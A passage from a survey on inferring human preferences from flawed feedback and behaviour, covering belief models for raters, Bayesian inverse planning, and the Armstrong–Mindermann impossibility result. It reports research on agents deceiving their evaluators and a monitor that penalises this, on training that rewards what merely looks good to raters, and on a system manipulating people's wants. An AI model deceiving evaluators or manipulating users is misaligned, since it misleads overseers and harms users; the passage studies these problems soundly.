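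The covering result needs one formula to translate both the real and the believed features, so the model must encode "the software works" in the same way as "the rater thinks the software works". If it encodes them separately, step 3 could attach the reward to the rater's opinion instead of to whether the software works. The full record of a run also shows what the rater will see, so in step 4 the method could go back to rewarding whatever looks good. It would then have the same flaw as standard RLHF, and the fit to the feedback would not reveal this.

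Completeness is also harder with a large network, which has thousands of internal features. Raters' beliefs would have to vary enough to separate the rewards of all the features that matter. The foundation model must also interpret the full record well enough to determine what really happened.

### What experiments show so far

Lang and Forré left testing the idea to future work, and nobody appears to have published a direct test since. Several related experiments are relevant to parts of it.

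Language models may be unable to represent a mistaken person's view without correcting it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (2026) had models play students with a particular misconception and then gave them feedback. A faithful simulation should change its answer when the feedback addresses that misconception, but not when it addresses a different one. Instead, the models tended to switch to the right answer whatever the feedback was, and stronger models did so more. This is discouraging for step 2, but the experiment examined only what the models wrote, and a model could represent the student's belief internally and still write the correct answer.

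There is better evidence that beliefs affect real raters' choices. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studied beliefs about how capable an agent is. For example, a rater might compare two routes for a car, a short one beside a cliff and a longer one well away from it. The short route is better if the car will drive perfectly from then on, and much worse if it won't. Priming human participants to think differently about the agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. In simulations, raters' assuming that the agent would act optimally was often a mistake.

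These are beliefs about what the system will do, so a model based only on what it has done would leave them out. *RLHS* (2025) makes a similar distinction between people who can't see what a system did and people who wrongly predict how its advice will turn out for them. The priming result also suggests that telling raters accurately what the system can do may be an easier remedy than modelling what they assume.

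A rater's beliefs can also change during rating, as they did when the freelancers studied by Recchia and colleagues researched GPT-4's answers online. A belief model for such raters would have to account for what they looked up as well as what the system showed them.

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that belief models need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for agents on open-ended tasks. The foundation-model proposal is meant to avoid this but is untested. Li, Liu and colleagues instead train a second AI model, a monitor, to read the full record of the agent's actions and write a critique, which a fixed verifier checks against the record. The monitor gains points for exposing deception and loses them for making false accusations or missing deception. The agent loses points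 when the verifier confirms that it deceived.

The paper proves that deception doesn't benefit an agent overall if the expected penalty exceeds the agent's gain from misleading its evaluator and the verifier's errors are small enough. In tests with small open-weight models, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-play. On web search and online shopping tasks, it beat them by 15.3% and 39.8% at succeeding without deception.

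This approach avoids modelling the rater, but it doesn't correct the rater's judgments. The agent's main reward, before penalties, still comes from an evaluator with a partial view. If raters undervalue quiet, competent work because they can't see it, the monitor has no deception to report, and the agent still has an incentive to print long logs. A belief model could in principle correct both errors, if developers can find out what raters believe.

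## Inferring preferences from behaviour with a model of flawed planning

People also reveal what they want through their behaviour, such as where they go for lunch or how they steer a vehicle. Like raters' judgments, this evidence is flawed, because people act on false beliefs, give in to temptation and fail to plan ahead.

Inferring preferences from behaviour again means modelling a person's mistakes and working backwards to their values. Unlike a single judgment, behaviour is a series of choices that affect one another, so the human model needs a planner. The planner turns the person's values into a course of action and includes any flaws in their planning.

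### Working backwards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, but many reward functions fit even under that assumption. A reward of zero everywhere fits anything a person does, since no other behaviour would have scored better. Ng and Russell therefore preferred reward functions under which the observed behaviour outscores the alternatives by as much as possible.

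People aren't optimal, so researchers soon replaced this assumption with Boltzmann-rational choice. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used it to calculate how probable each goal is, given what a person has done. In outline, Bayesian inverse planning works as follows:

1. List the goals the person might have and give each a prior probability. Fuller models also list possible beliefs and biases.
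2. For each combination, simulate how such a person would plan, to get the probability of every action they might take.
3. Multiply together the probabilities of the actions the person actually took. The result is the likelihood of that combination.
4. Multiply each likelihood by its prior, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the posterior probabilities.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

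P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this about each other. In each of two experiments, 16 people watched a dot representing an alien move through a maze towards one of three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. If the dot went around the wall, people thought it was less likely to be heading for the goal just beyond the gap, because it could have taken the short cut, and inverse planning gives the same result.

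A model in which the dot had one fixed goal correlated with people's ratings at 0.82, and a model in which the goal could change reached 0.97. But a crude rule that took the goal to be whatever the dot last moved towards reached 0.96, so most of these mazes were too easy to show a need for inverse planning. The rule failed mainly where the latest steps were ambiguous but the earlier route gave information about the goal. In the second experiment, people saw the whole path and then judged what the dot had been aiming for at an earlier point. The gaps were wider in this experiment, with correlations of 0.57 for the fixed goal, 0.95 for the changing goal and 0.91 for the rule.

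In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model matched people best with β at 0.5, and the changing-goal model with β at 2. The fixed-goal model can account for the dot turning round only as noise. A low β allows for that noise, but it also makes every other step weaker evidence of the goal.

### A meal, a snack and a change of mind

People tend to value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and the first part of the wait lowers its value most. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models this with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward by 1 + k × delay, where k sets how impatient the person is. This explains why someone might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

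For example, a person with k = 1 might value a snack at 6 and a meal at 10. The snack bar is on the way to the restaurant, two steps before it.

| When the person chooses | Snack | Meal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting out (snack 4 steps away, meal 6) | 6 / 5 = 1.20 | 10 / 7 = 1.43 | Meal |
| At the snack bar (snack 0 steps away, meal 2) | 6 / 1 = 6.00 | 10 / 3 = 3.33 | Snack |

The person sets out for the restaurant but stops at the snack bar, although their values don't change along the way. Walking four steps makes the snack five times as attractive as it was before, but makes the meal only 2.3 times as attractive.

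We can infer those values by comparing four hypotheses, each with a prior of 25%. The person values either the meal or the snack at 10 and the other at 6, and either discounts with k = 1 or doesn't discount at all. With β = 1, each choice has a probability of σ(the difference in discounted value), assuming the person expects to stick to the plan.

| Values | Discounts? | Sets out for the meal | Stops for the snack | Both | Posterior |
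|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meal 10, snack 6 | No | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Snack 10, meal 6 | No | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Meal 10, snack 6 | Yes | 0.557 | 0.935 | 0.521 | 65% |
| Snack 10, meal 6 | Yes | 0.242 | 1.000 | 0.242 | 30% |

Without the discounting hypotheses, only the first two rows remain, and each gets 50% because one of the two choices must have been a slip and there is no way to tell which. With discounting included, the meal is about 67% likely to be the real preference. If the same two choices are repeated five days in a row, this rises to 98%, while an algorithm that ignores discounting still gives 50%.

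With more data, an algorithm that ignores discounting can become confident and wrong. Over many days, this person would choose the meal 56% of the time when setting out and 6.5% of the time at the snack bar. Fitting a single reward gap to equal numbers of both choices makes the snack better by 0.8. Fitting the discounting model instead gives two equations,

meal / 7 − snack / 5 = 0.23 and meal / 3 − snack = −2.67

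and the only solution is a meal worth 10 and a snack worth 6.

This requires choices made at different distances. If the developers know only what the person ended up eating, they have only the second equation. A meal worth 10 and a snack worth 6 satisfy it, but so do a meal worth 3 and a snack worth 3.67, which would mean the person prefers the snack. If the developers also have to estimate k, they need choices at a third distance.

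### Knowing one's own weakness

People who discount in the same way can still act differently, because they may differ in how well they predict their own future choices. Evans and colleagues distinguish a *naive* person, who expects to go on weighing the options as they do now, from a *sophisticated* person, who knows that the snack will be harder to resist up close.

In the example, the naive person takes the route past the snack bar, planning not to stop. The sophisticated person looks for another route. If a detour reaches the restaurant in 7 steps, the meal is worth 10 / 8 = 1.25 at the outset, more than the snack's 1.20, so they take the detour. If it needs 8 steps, the meal is worth only 1.11, and they head for the snack from the start. An observer who didn't know about the two types could easily conclude from the detour that this person likes long walks, or from the snack that they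 don't care for restaurants.

Evans and colleagues put both types in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. The other branch is closer to her starting point, so this would be a poor route if she had wanted doughnuts all along. Beth, who is sophisticated, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop.

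Their algorithm infers the person's values, type, impatience (k), noise and beliefs about which places are open together from such routes. It divides each continuous quantity into a grid, simulates a person for every combination, and compares the simulated choices with the real ones. Each place can give one reward on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that is especially tempting up close.

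For Alice, the algorithm infers either that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

Beth's route becomes ambiguous if the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She could have been avoiding doughnuts, or going for noodles and then settled for the café. The algorithm tracks how her possible beliefs and preferences are connected. If Beth was sure the noodle shop was open, her route suggests that she likes noodles. If she knew it was closed, the route is no evidence about whether she likes them.

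In a third scenario, someone eats doughnuts on two days out of three and takes the long way to the café on the third. The algorithm gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A model without discounting infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the trip to the café as noise.

### Do people draw the same conclusions?

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against human judgment in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw two earlier lunches that suggested a preference for the café and then rated four explanations of either Alice's route or Beth's. The top-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

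In the second, people saw only one route and explained it in their own words (31 for Alice, 40 for Beth). They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs or ordinary preferences, such as liking the second doughnut branch better than the first. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation. Temptation explains the routes only if the person's values fall within a narrow range, so it is a less likely explanation when nothing else is known about the person.

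Of the 50 people asked about the three lunches in the third experiment, 54% said the person preferred the café. This is close to the model's 59% but also to an even split, so it is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café despite the doughnuts.

A more basic limit of these experiments is that Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real preferences against which to check the answer. Agreement with observers shows that the model captures how people explain each other's behaviour, but observers may misjudge how often others are giving in to temptation. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgment. They also mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that ignores this person's regret could predict their smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value, so accurate predictions aren't a sufficient test either.

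### Mistakes about what an action will do

Beth may have been wrong about a fact about the town, but people can also be wrong about how the world responds to their actions. A driver who doesn't notice ice on the road may brake in the usual place and slide to a stop in the middle of a junction. If an algorithm's model of the road includes the ice, and the algorithm is designed on the assumption that the driver knows about it, the algorithm will infer that the driver wanted to stop there.

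In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) treat such behaviour as nearly optimal for the world the person believes in. They start with tasks whose goals they know and search for the beliefs about physics that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer rewards on tasks whose goals they don't know. The known tasks serve the same purpose as known-answer questions do for raters.

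One known task isn't enough to infer what a person believes their actions will do. If the goal is always to reach the same flag, a belief that every action leads straight to the flag explains anything the person does. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks and require the same beliefs to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. They can also restrict those beliefs to outcomes that some available action could actually produce.

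In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the rewards of people with false beliefs about movement, while the new method recovered them accurately. Estimating the rewards and beliefs together, without the known tasks, did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

The researchers then tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, and played as though gravity were weaker than it was. The fitted beliefs described a slower game, in which their actions would have made more sense. To help the players, the software used these beliefs to work out where they expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would really take it there. Players landed successfully more often, and their average agreement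 that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

This is good evidence that false beliefs about physics affect real behaviour, but it doesn't test reward inference, which the researchers tried only on simulated people. The help also slowed the craft by 30% on average, which might make the game easier whatever the player believes, and the study compared the help only with no help. The fitted beliefs had at most seven adjustable numbers, far fewer than beliefs about an office or a hospital would need.

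### Failing to think far enough ahead

Someone with accurate beliefs and no impatience can still plan badly, because nobody can think through every consequence. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. Each time, the simulated person examines a limited number of possible positions, tending to start with those that look closest to the goal. The limit varies at random and is usually moderate. The person then follows the best partial plan they have found until it runs out.

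The main test in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) is a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one example, the player wants the red gem, which is behind two doors, but uses a key on the first door without collecting the other keys and gets stuck at the second. Human observers recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the player would never reach the gem.

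The usual Boltzmann model instead assumes that the player has worked out the consequences of every action and only occasionally slips. A player who wanted the red gem would then almost certainly have fetched the other keys first, so opening the door counts as evidence against that goal. The inferred goal switches to the yellow gem, the only one the player can still reach without a key. An assistant that used this model would stop helping with the real goal just when the player had got into trouble.

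Alanqary and colleagues model two kinds of mistake in addition to limited planning. People sometimes carry out an action they didn't intend, like dropping a block. They may also briefly confuse their goal with a similar one. In a spelling game with lettered blocks, for example, a player who wants to spell "pear" stacks "paer". The Boltzmann model then rates "reap" as the more likely goal because it takes fewer moves to reach from there, while human observers and the fuller model rate "pear" as more likely.

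Over 16 action sequences in each game, the fuller model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the maze (18 people) and 0.86 in the spelling game (27 people). The Boltzmann model did slightly better in the maze on sequences where the only mistakes were unintended actions. In the spelling game, it also did well on planning mistakes that took only one or two moves to undo, presumably because these look much like unintended actions. The fuller model's extra complexity helps when a mistake is large or permanent. However, the researchers designed the sequences to contain the kinds of mistakes their model covers, so the results don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary behaviour.

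### What the calculation costs

Inverse planning can take a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to solve a planning problem for every hypothesis. Suppose the model for a town like Alice's has six parameters (the rewards of three restaurants, one belief, impatience and noise), each with ten possible values. With three types of planner, the algorithm has to simulate 3 million people. Each further bias with ten possible strengths multiplies this number by ten.

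Planning gets harder as the number of possible situations grows. The usual Boltzmann model needs the value of every situation under every goal before it can interpret the first action. Assuming that people plan only a little at a time avoids most of this work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm keeps a pool of guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each action, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted that action, and it plans further only where a guess's plan has run out or no longer applies. It can also replace weak guesses with copies of stronger ones.

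They compared this with Boltzmann-based inference on four tasks. The table gives the time each method needed before the first action, and how often it ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the actions.

| Task | Possible situations | Start-up time, limited planning | Start-up time, Boltzmann | True goal first, limited planning | True goal first, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 125 | 13 s | 2 s | 67% | 92% |
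| Maze with keys | about 10⁵ | 3 s | 3,326 s | 74% | 33% |
| Spelling with blocks | about 10⁵ | 21 s | 687 s | 91% | 56% |
| Attacks on computer servers | about 10³⁰ | 375 s | 18,038 s | 87% | 5% |

In the maze and the server task, which had 3 and 20 possible goals, the Boltzmann method did no better than guessing because it hadn't finished calculating the values. A version that was given in advance the situations that would come up, which is impossible in practice, was more accurate than the limited-planning method on all four tasks at this stage of the task. The table therefore mostly shows the benefit of needing less computation, not that limited planning describes behaviour more accurately.

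The limited-planning model itself also generated some of the test behaviour, which favours the method that assumes that model. The method still did reasonably well on behaviour from five people, scoring 79% in the maze and 73% in the spelling game. In a small pilot with eight observers, its inferences about the maze correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann version that knew the situations in advance.

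Developers can save much more effort by not modelling individual biases at all. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, keep the Boltzmann model but measure β by asking people to pursue a few goals that the researchers have chosen. Using the measured β led to better reward learning than assuming β = 1, even when people had systematic biases such as short-sightedness. Developers can also use it to choose which feedback to ask for, because demonstrations give more information about a person's values than comparisons do when β is high, and less when it is low.

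Measuring β is a sensible default when biases mostly make behaviour erratic. But a measured β can't undo a reversal like the one at the snack bar, just as tuning β couldn't correct the raters' length bias. When a bias makes people consistently choose what they value less, developers still have to model that bias.

### Using language models to supply the hypotheses

In the studies described so far, researchers wrote the list of possible goals by hand. This works when the goal is one of three gems or five words, but people's real goals are hard to capture in a short list. Several groups have since used language models to propose possible goals and estimate how likely each action would be given each goal.

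*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tested this on a restaurant task much like Alice's. Someone starts near an open Chinese restaurant, walks until they can see that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food, even though a Mexican restaurant is open. The natural explanation is that they like Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

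GPT-4o wrote a list of 20 possible preferences. When asked directly which one explained the behaviour, it gave the natural explanation a probability of 1.2%, less than the 5% that an even spread would give. In the combined method, GPT-4o only estimated the probability of each action under each preference, and a separate program applied Bayes' rule. This raised the probability to 48.4%. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person still walked away, the figure correctly fell to 0.3%. Two other prompting methods, which had GPT-4o reason and reflect in several rounds, made it more confident that the person preferred Chinese food. An algorithm that takes the final choice at face value makes the same mistake.

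*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets the language model decide what kind of human model to use. The system starts with as few mental states as possible, perhaps only a goal. If the posterior is too uncertain, the system adds others, such as what the person saw or believed, or looks further back in time. Across five sets of test questions about what characters want, believe or will do, it answered 80.9% correctly, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% when people specified the human models. The system calls the language model many times. It discards unlikely hypotheses early, and without this step it used 53% more text for similar accuracy.

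Both comparisons used GPT-4o, and current models are far stronger, so the advantage over asking a model directly may now be smaller. Apart from any gain in accuracy, keeping the calculation separate lets developers see which beliefs and goals produced a conclusion and change them if they are wrong.

*AutoToM* is limited as a way to correct for human bias because it can add goals, beliefs and observations to its model of a person, but not impatience or limited planning. It also stops expanding the model once it is confident enough, even if it is wrong. Given only a record of snacks bought at the snack bar, a model without discounting quickly becomes almost certain that the person prefers snacks, and nothing in that result would prompt the system to look for another explanation.

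The language model's estimates can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report inaccurate probabilities when several hypotheses are similar. Biased people may be especially hard to simulate, since language models playing students with a misconception tended to drift towards the right answer. Training may help. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes training a small language model to estimate the probabilities of actions, then using it to steer a larger model without that training. To use this approach for biased behaviour, developers would need examples from people whose goals and biases they already know.

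## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

Inverse planning needs a list of the mistakes people might make, and its conclusions depend on that list. It would be better to do without a list, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without further assumptions, an algorithm can't learn people's values and biases together from their behaviour, however much of it the algorithm sees.

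They make the problem as easy as possible by supposing that the algorithm already knows how the world works and what the person would do in every situation. The only task left is to divide this behaviour, π, into a reward function R and a planner p, which contains all the person's biases. A pair is *compatible* with the behaviour if

p(R) = π

Nothing the person does can favour one compatible pair over another, because all of them predict every action correctly.

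### Three people who always pick cake

Suppose someone always picks cake over salad. At least three descriptions fit.

| Person | Value of cake | Value of salad | How they choose | What they would be better off with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Take the option they value most | Cake |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Take the option they value least | Salad |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Take cake, whatever it is worth | Either |

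Longer menus don't help us tell them apart. Suppose the cake-lover values fruit at 0.6 and the cake-hater values it at −0.6. If the cake runs out, the cake-lover takes fruit because it is the best option left, and the cake-hater takes it because it is the worst. The creature of habit takes it because it comes next on a fixed list. Asking them doesn't help either, because answering is also behaviour. A cake-hater who always works against their own interests will say they love cake if that gets them more of it.

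Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

Bayesian inference doesn't avoid the problem. In the example of the meal and the snack, the probability that the person prefers the meal rose as they repeated the same choices. But every hypothesis assumed that the person was trying to get what they value. Suppose we pair each hypothesis with an equally probable one in which the values are negated and the planner pursues whatever the person values least. The two hypotheses in each pair fit the choices equally well but imply opposite preferences. The probability that the person prefers the meal is then 50%, and it is still 50%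 after a thousand days.

### How much an AI system could lose

The *regret* of a course of action is the value of the best available option minus the value the person actually gets. Suppose an AI system orders dessert for ten days with no information about whether the person is the cake-lover or the cake-hater. Ordering cake every day has a regret of 0 for the cake-lover and 10 for the cake-hater, and ordering salad every day swaps the two numbers. Ordering each for five days has a regret of 5 for both. No plan has a lower worst-case regret, because the two regrets always add up to 10.

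The general proof also pairs a reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any plan can achieve under R, and let V be the total that the system's plan achieves. The plan's regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the plan achieves −V, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the half-maximal regret bound. Whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

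*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) first proved this for systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to people by treating biased behaviour as a corrupted version of ideal behaviour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar theorem with an even simpler example. If an agent can't tell which of two places is the rewarded one, it can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

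The bound describes the worst case, which may be very unlikely. A system that treated cake-lovers as much more common than cake-haters could reasonably order cake every day, but it couldn't have learned how common each group is from watching people choose desserts.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. This rule does not reliably exclude explanations that seem far-fetched, such as people being perfectly anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, and describe three "degenerate" pairs that are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be.

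| Degenerate pair | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0 for everything | Ignore the reward and do what π does |
| Obedience | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Reversed obedience | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward |

The second row describes a perfectly rational person who wants only to act exactly as they do. The argument that all three are short goes as follows:

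1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. Add an instruction to run its planner on its reward function. The result is a program for the behaviour π, and it is only slightly longer.
3. Add a few lines to turn π into a degenerate pair. For obedience, the reward function checks whether an action matches π, and the planner loops over the possible actions and keeps the best.

If the shortest pair took a million bits and the extra lines took 200, no degenerate pair would need more than 1,000,200.

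The "reasonable" pair of planner p and reward function R, the one that matches human judgments about the person's values and biases, also has a simple rival. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. The rival adds only two minus signs, but a system that adopted it would work against everything the person wants. The same symmetry appears on a small scale in Dawid and Skene's method, where assuming that raters are usually right fits the data no better than assuming that they are usually wrong.

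Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't exclude the habit pair, which runs about as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't exclude it either, and requiring a simple planner favours the obedience pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a new pair could meet this requirement by using habit in some situations and obedience in the rest.

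### What is proved and what is argued

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner | Proved |
| Some reward function gives every plan at least half the maximum regret | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are close to the shortest compatible pair | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
| Negating both parts of a pair barely changes its length | Proved for "reasonable" programming languages |
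| The reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest one | Conjectured |

The condition about languages is necessary because a program's length depends on the language. In a contrived language, the single character 0 could stand for the reasonable pair. Here, a language counts as reasonable if it takes only a few lines to express operations like looping over actions or changing a sign. How to define reasonableness in general is an open problem.

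Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. The first is that a reasonable pair must specify every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods (an example of anchoring). A reasonable pair must specify how large this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that people's judgments about what is rational depend on details that the behaviour doesn't determine. Americans and Indians have explained the same actions in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success.

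These arguments don't establish the conjecture, because they suggest only that the reasonable pair is long, not that it is longer than the degenerate pairs. Any program for human behaviour will be long, since a human brain produces that behaviour. If people pursue values by flawed planning, the reasonable pair might itself be the shortest program for the behaviour. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since each has to contain a program for the behaviour. Failing to find a short program also doesn't show that none exists, just as physicists' failure to find a complete set of laws doesn't show that there isn't one.

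A reviewer of a draft of the paper made a related criticism, asking for more rigorous support for its assumption about complexity (NIPS published reviews, 2018). The reviewer later found the researchers' explanation convincing and considered the result about simplicity more important than the regret bound, which was already known.

A program that is "almost as short" can still be much less probable. The usual simplicity prior halves a program's probability for every extra bit, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. Occam's razor might therefore work better against the habit and obedience pairs than the table suggests. It remains unreliable against negation, where a difference of a few bits could favour either side, depending on how the programming language handles signs and not on what the person wants.

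Two explanations of a person's preferences can make identical predictions about that person and still lead an AI system to treat them in opposite ways. By contrast, a degenerate theory in physics can be harmless in practice. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by Armstrong, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. Anyone who used this theory would make the same predictions and build the same satellites.

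The ambiguity is more serious if the system can influence behaviour. Suppose a manipulative advertisement gets someone to buy a product. Perhaps they now want it, or perhaps the advertisement overrode preferences that haven't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both accounts can fit the person's behaviour. A system that gives the first account even a small probability might benefit from manipulating people into wanting something easy to provide, as long as this does little harm under the second account.

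### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Even perfectly rational behaviour can fit many reward functions, as Ng and Russell noted when they introduced the problem. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the causes into two groups. One is *representational* ambiguity, which comes mostly from the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change which action is best. This group also includes constant rewards, which fit any behaviour.

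*Experimental* ambiguity arises because a person's behaviour in one environment reveals too little about their preferences, and it can be resolved by observing them in other environments. For example, suppose a rational person values salad at 0, cake at 1 and fruit somewhere in between. If they choose fruit over a gamble with equal chances of cake and salad, they value fruit at 0.5 or more, so the next gamble can offer a 75% chance of cake. Each choice halves the remaining range, and ten choices determine the value of fruit to within 0.001.

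Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can decide how actions lead to outcomes, a small number of experiments is enough in general, and that number grows only logarithmically. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

These results assume that the person always chooses optimally. The cake-hater would make the same ten choices as the cake-lover, and the algorithm would attribute the cake-lover's values to both.

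### Why better predictions don't help

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use these to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers even this problem wide open, and real developers have far less data and computing power.

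Machine learning researchers normally judge a model by how well it predicts. A perfect prediction of someone's behaviour lets a system imitate that person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the system needs a model of which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair" rather than a detail to add later. Predictive accuracy doesn't show which behaviour reflects values and which reflects errors, so more data and larger networks won't separate the two on their own.

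Asking what the brain is "really" optimising doesn't help much either. Christiano suspects the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which isn't what we mean by a person's values. Progress in cognitive science might show that the question has no well-defined answer.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of errors is good enough. Such tasks include driving from one place to another, but probably not designing a city or running a company. Most successful tests of preference inference have used narrow tasks like mazes and simple games, so they are weak evidence that the same methods would work on decisions with broad consequences.

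### Where the missing information could come from

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The impossibility result applies to these judgements too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a plausible preference or a reasonable way to act.

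Three diners might order cake for different reasons: one because it is at the top of the menu, another because a friend ordered it, and the last because it tastes good. Most people would call the first choice a bias and the last a preference, but they might disagree about the second. An AI system could try to learn the assumptions behind these judgments. But it would first have to assume that the judgments are worth following, and people's judgments vary between cultures and even with the order of questions.

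A weak assumption, such as that people usually choose what they value, may not be enough. It rules out someone who is anti-rational about everything, but not someone who is sensible about everything except dessert. A comment on Armstrong's post gives more realistic examples. An AI system might infer that someone who drinks coffee every day would rather not, but can't wake up without it. By similar reasoning, it might infer that people want heroin and are making a mistake by never trying it, because once they tried it, they would behave as though they wanted it. Most of us find the first inference plausible and the second absurd, but behaviour alone doesn't explain why.

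A stricter test requires one planner to explain a person's behaviour on many tasks, with a simple reward function for each. The obedience pair fails because every new task needs another complicated reward function. The negated pair still passes, so to rule it out we would also have to assume that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational. Some algorithms that learn biases from data rely on assumptions like these.

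Developers could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong hand in a poker game against Bob. Bob can beat it only with one particular pair of cards, but he is betting with great confidence. Alice decides to stay in the hand. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose.

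If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimates the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it stays in when the chance of winning is high or low. Her action doesn't provide this evidence, but the code helps only if we know that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents the chance of winning. Brains have no labels, so we would need further assumptions to decide which brain activity represents a goal and which represents a belief.

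Tasks where the developers already know the person's goal are probably the most practical source of information. Reddy and colleagues used such tasks to infer what people believed about physics before inferring their rewards. In the dessert example, we could pay people to win a simple game. The cake-lover would try to win, while the cake-hater's planner would make them lose.

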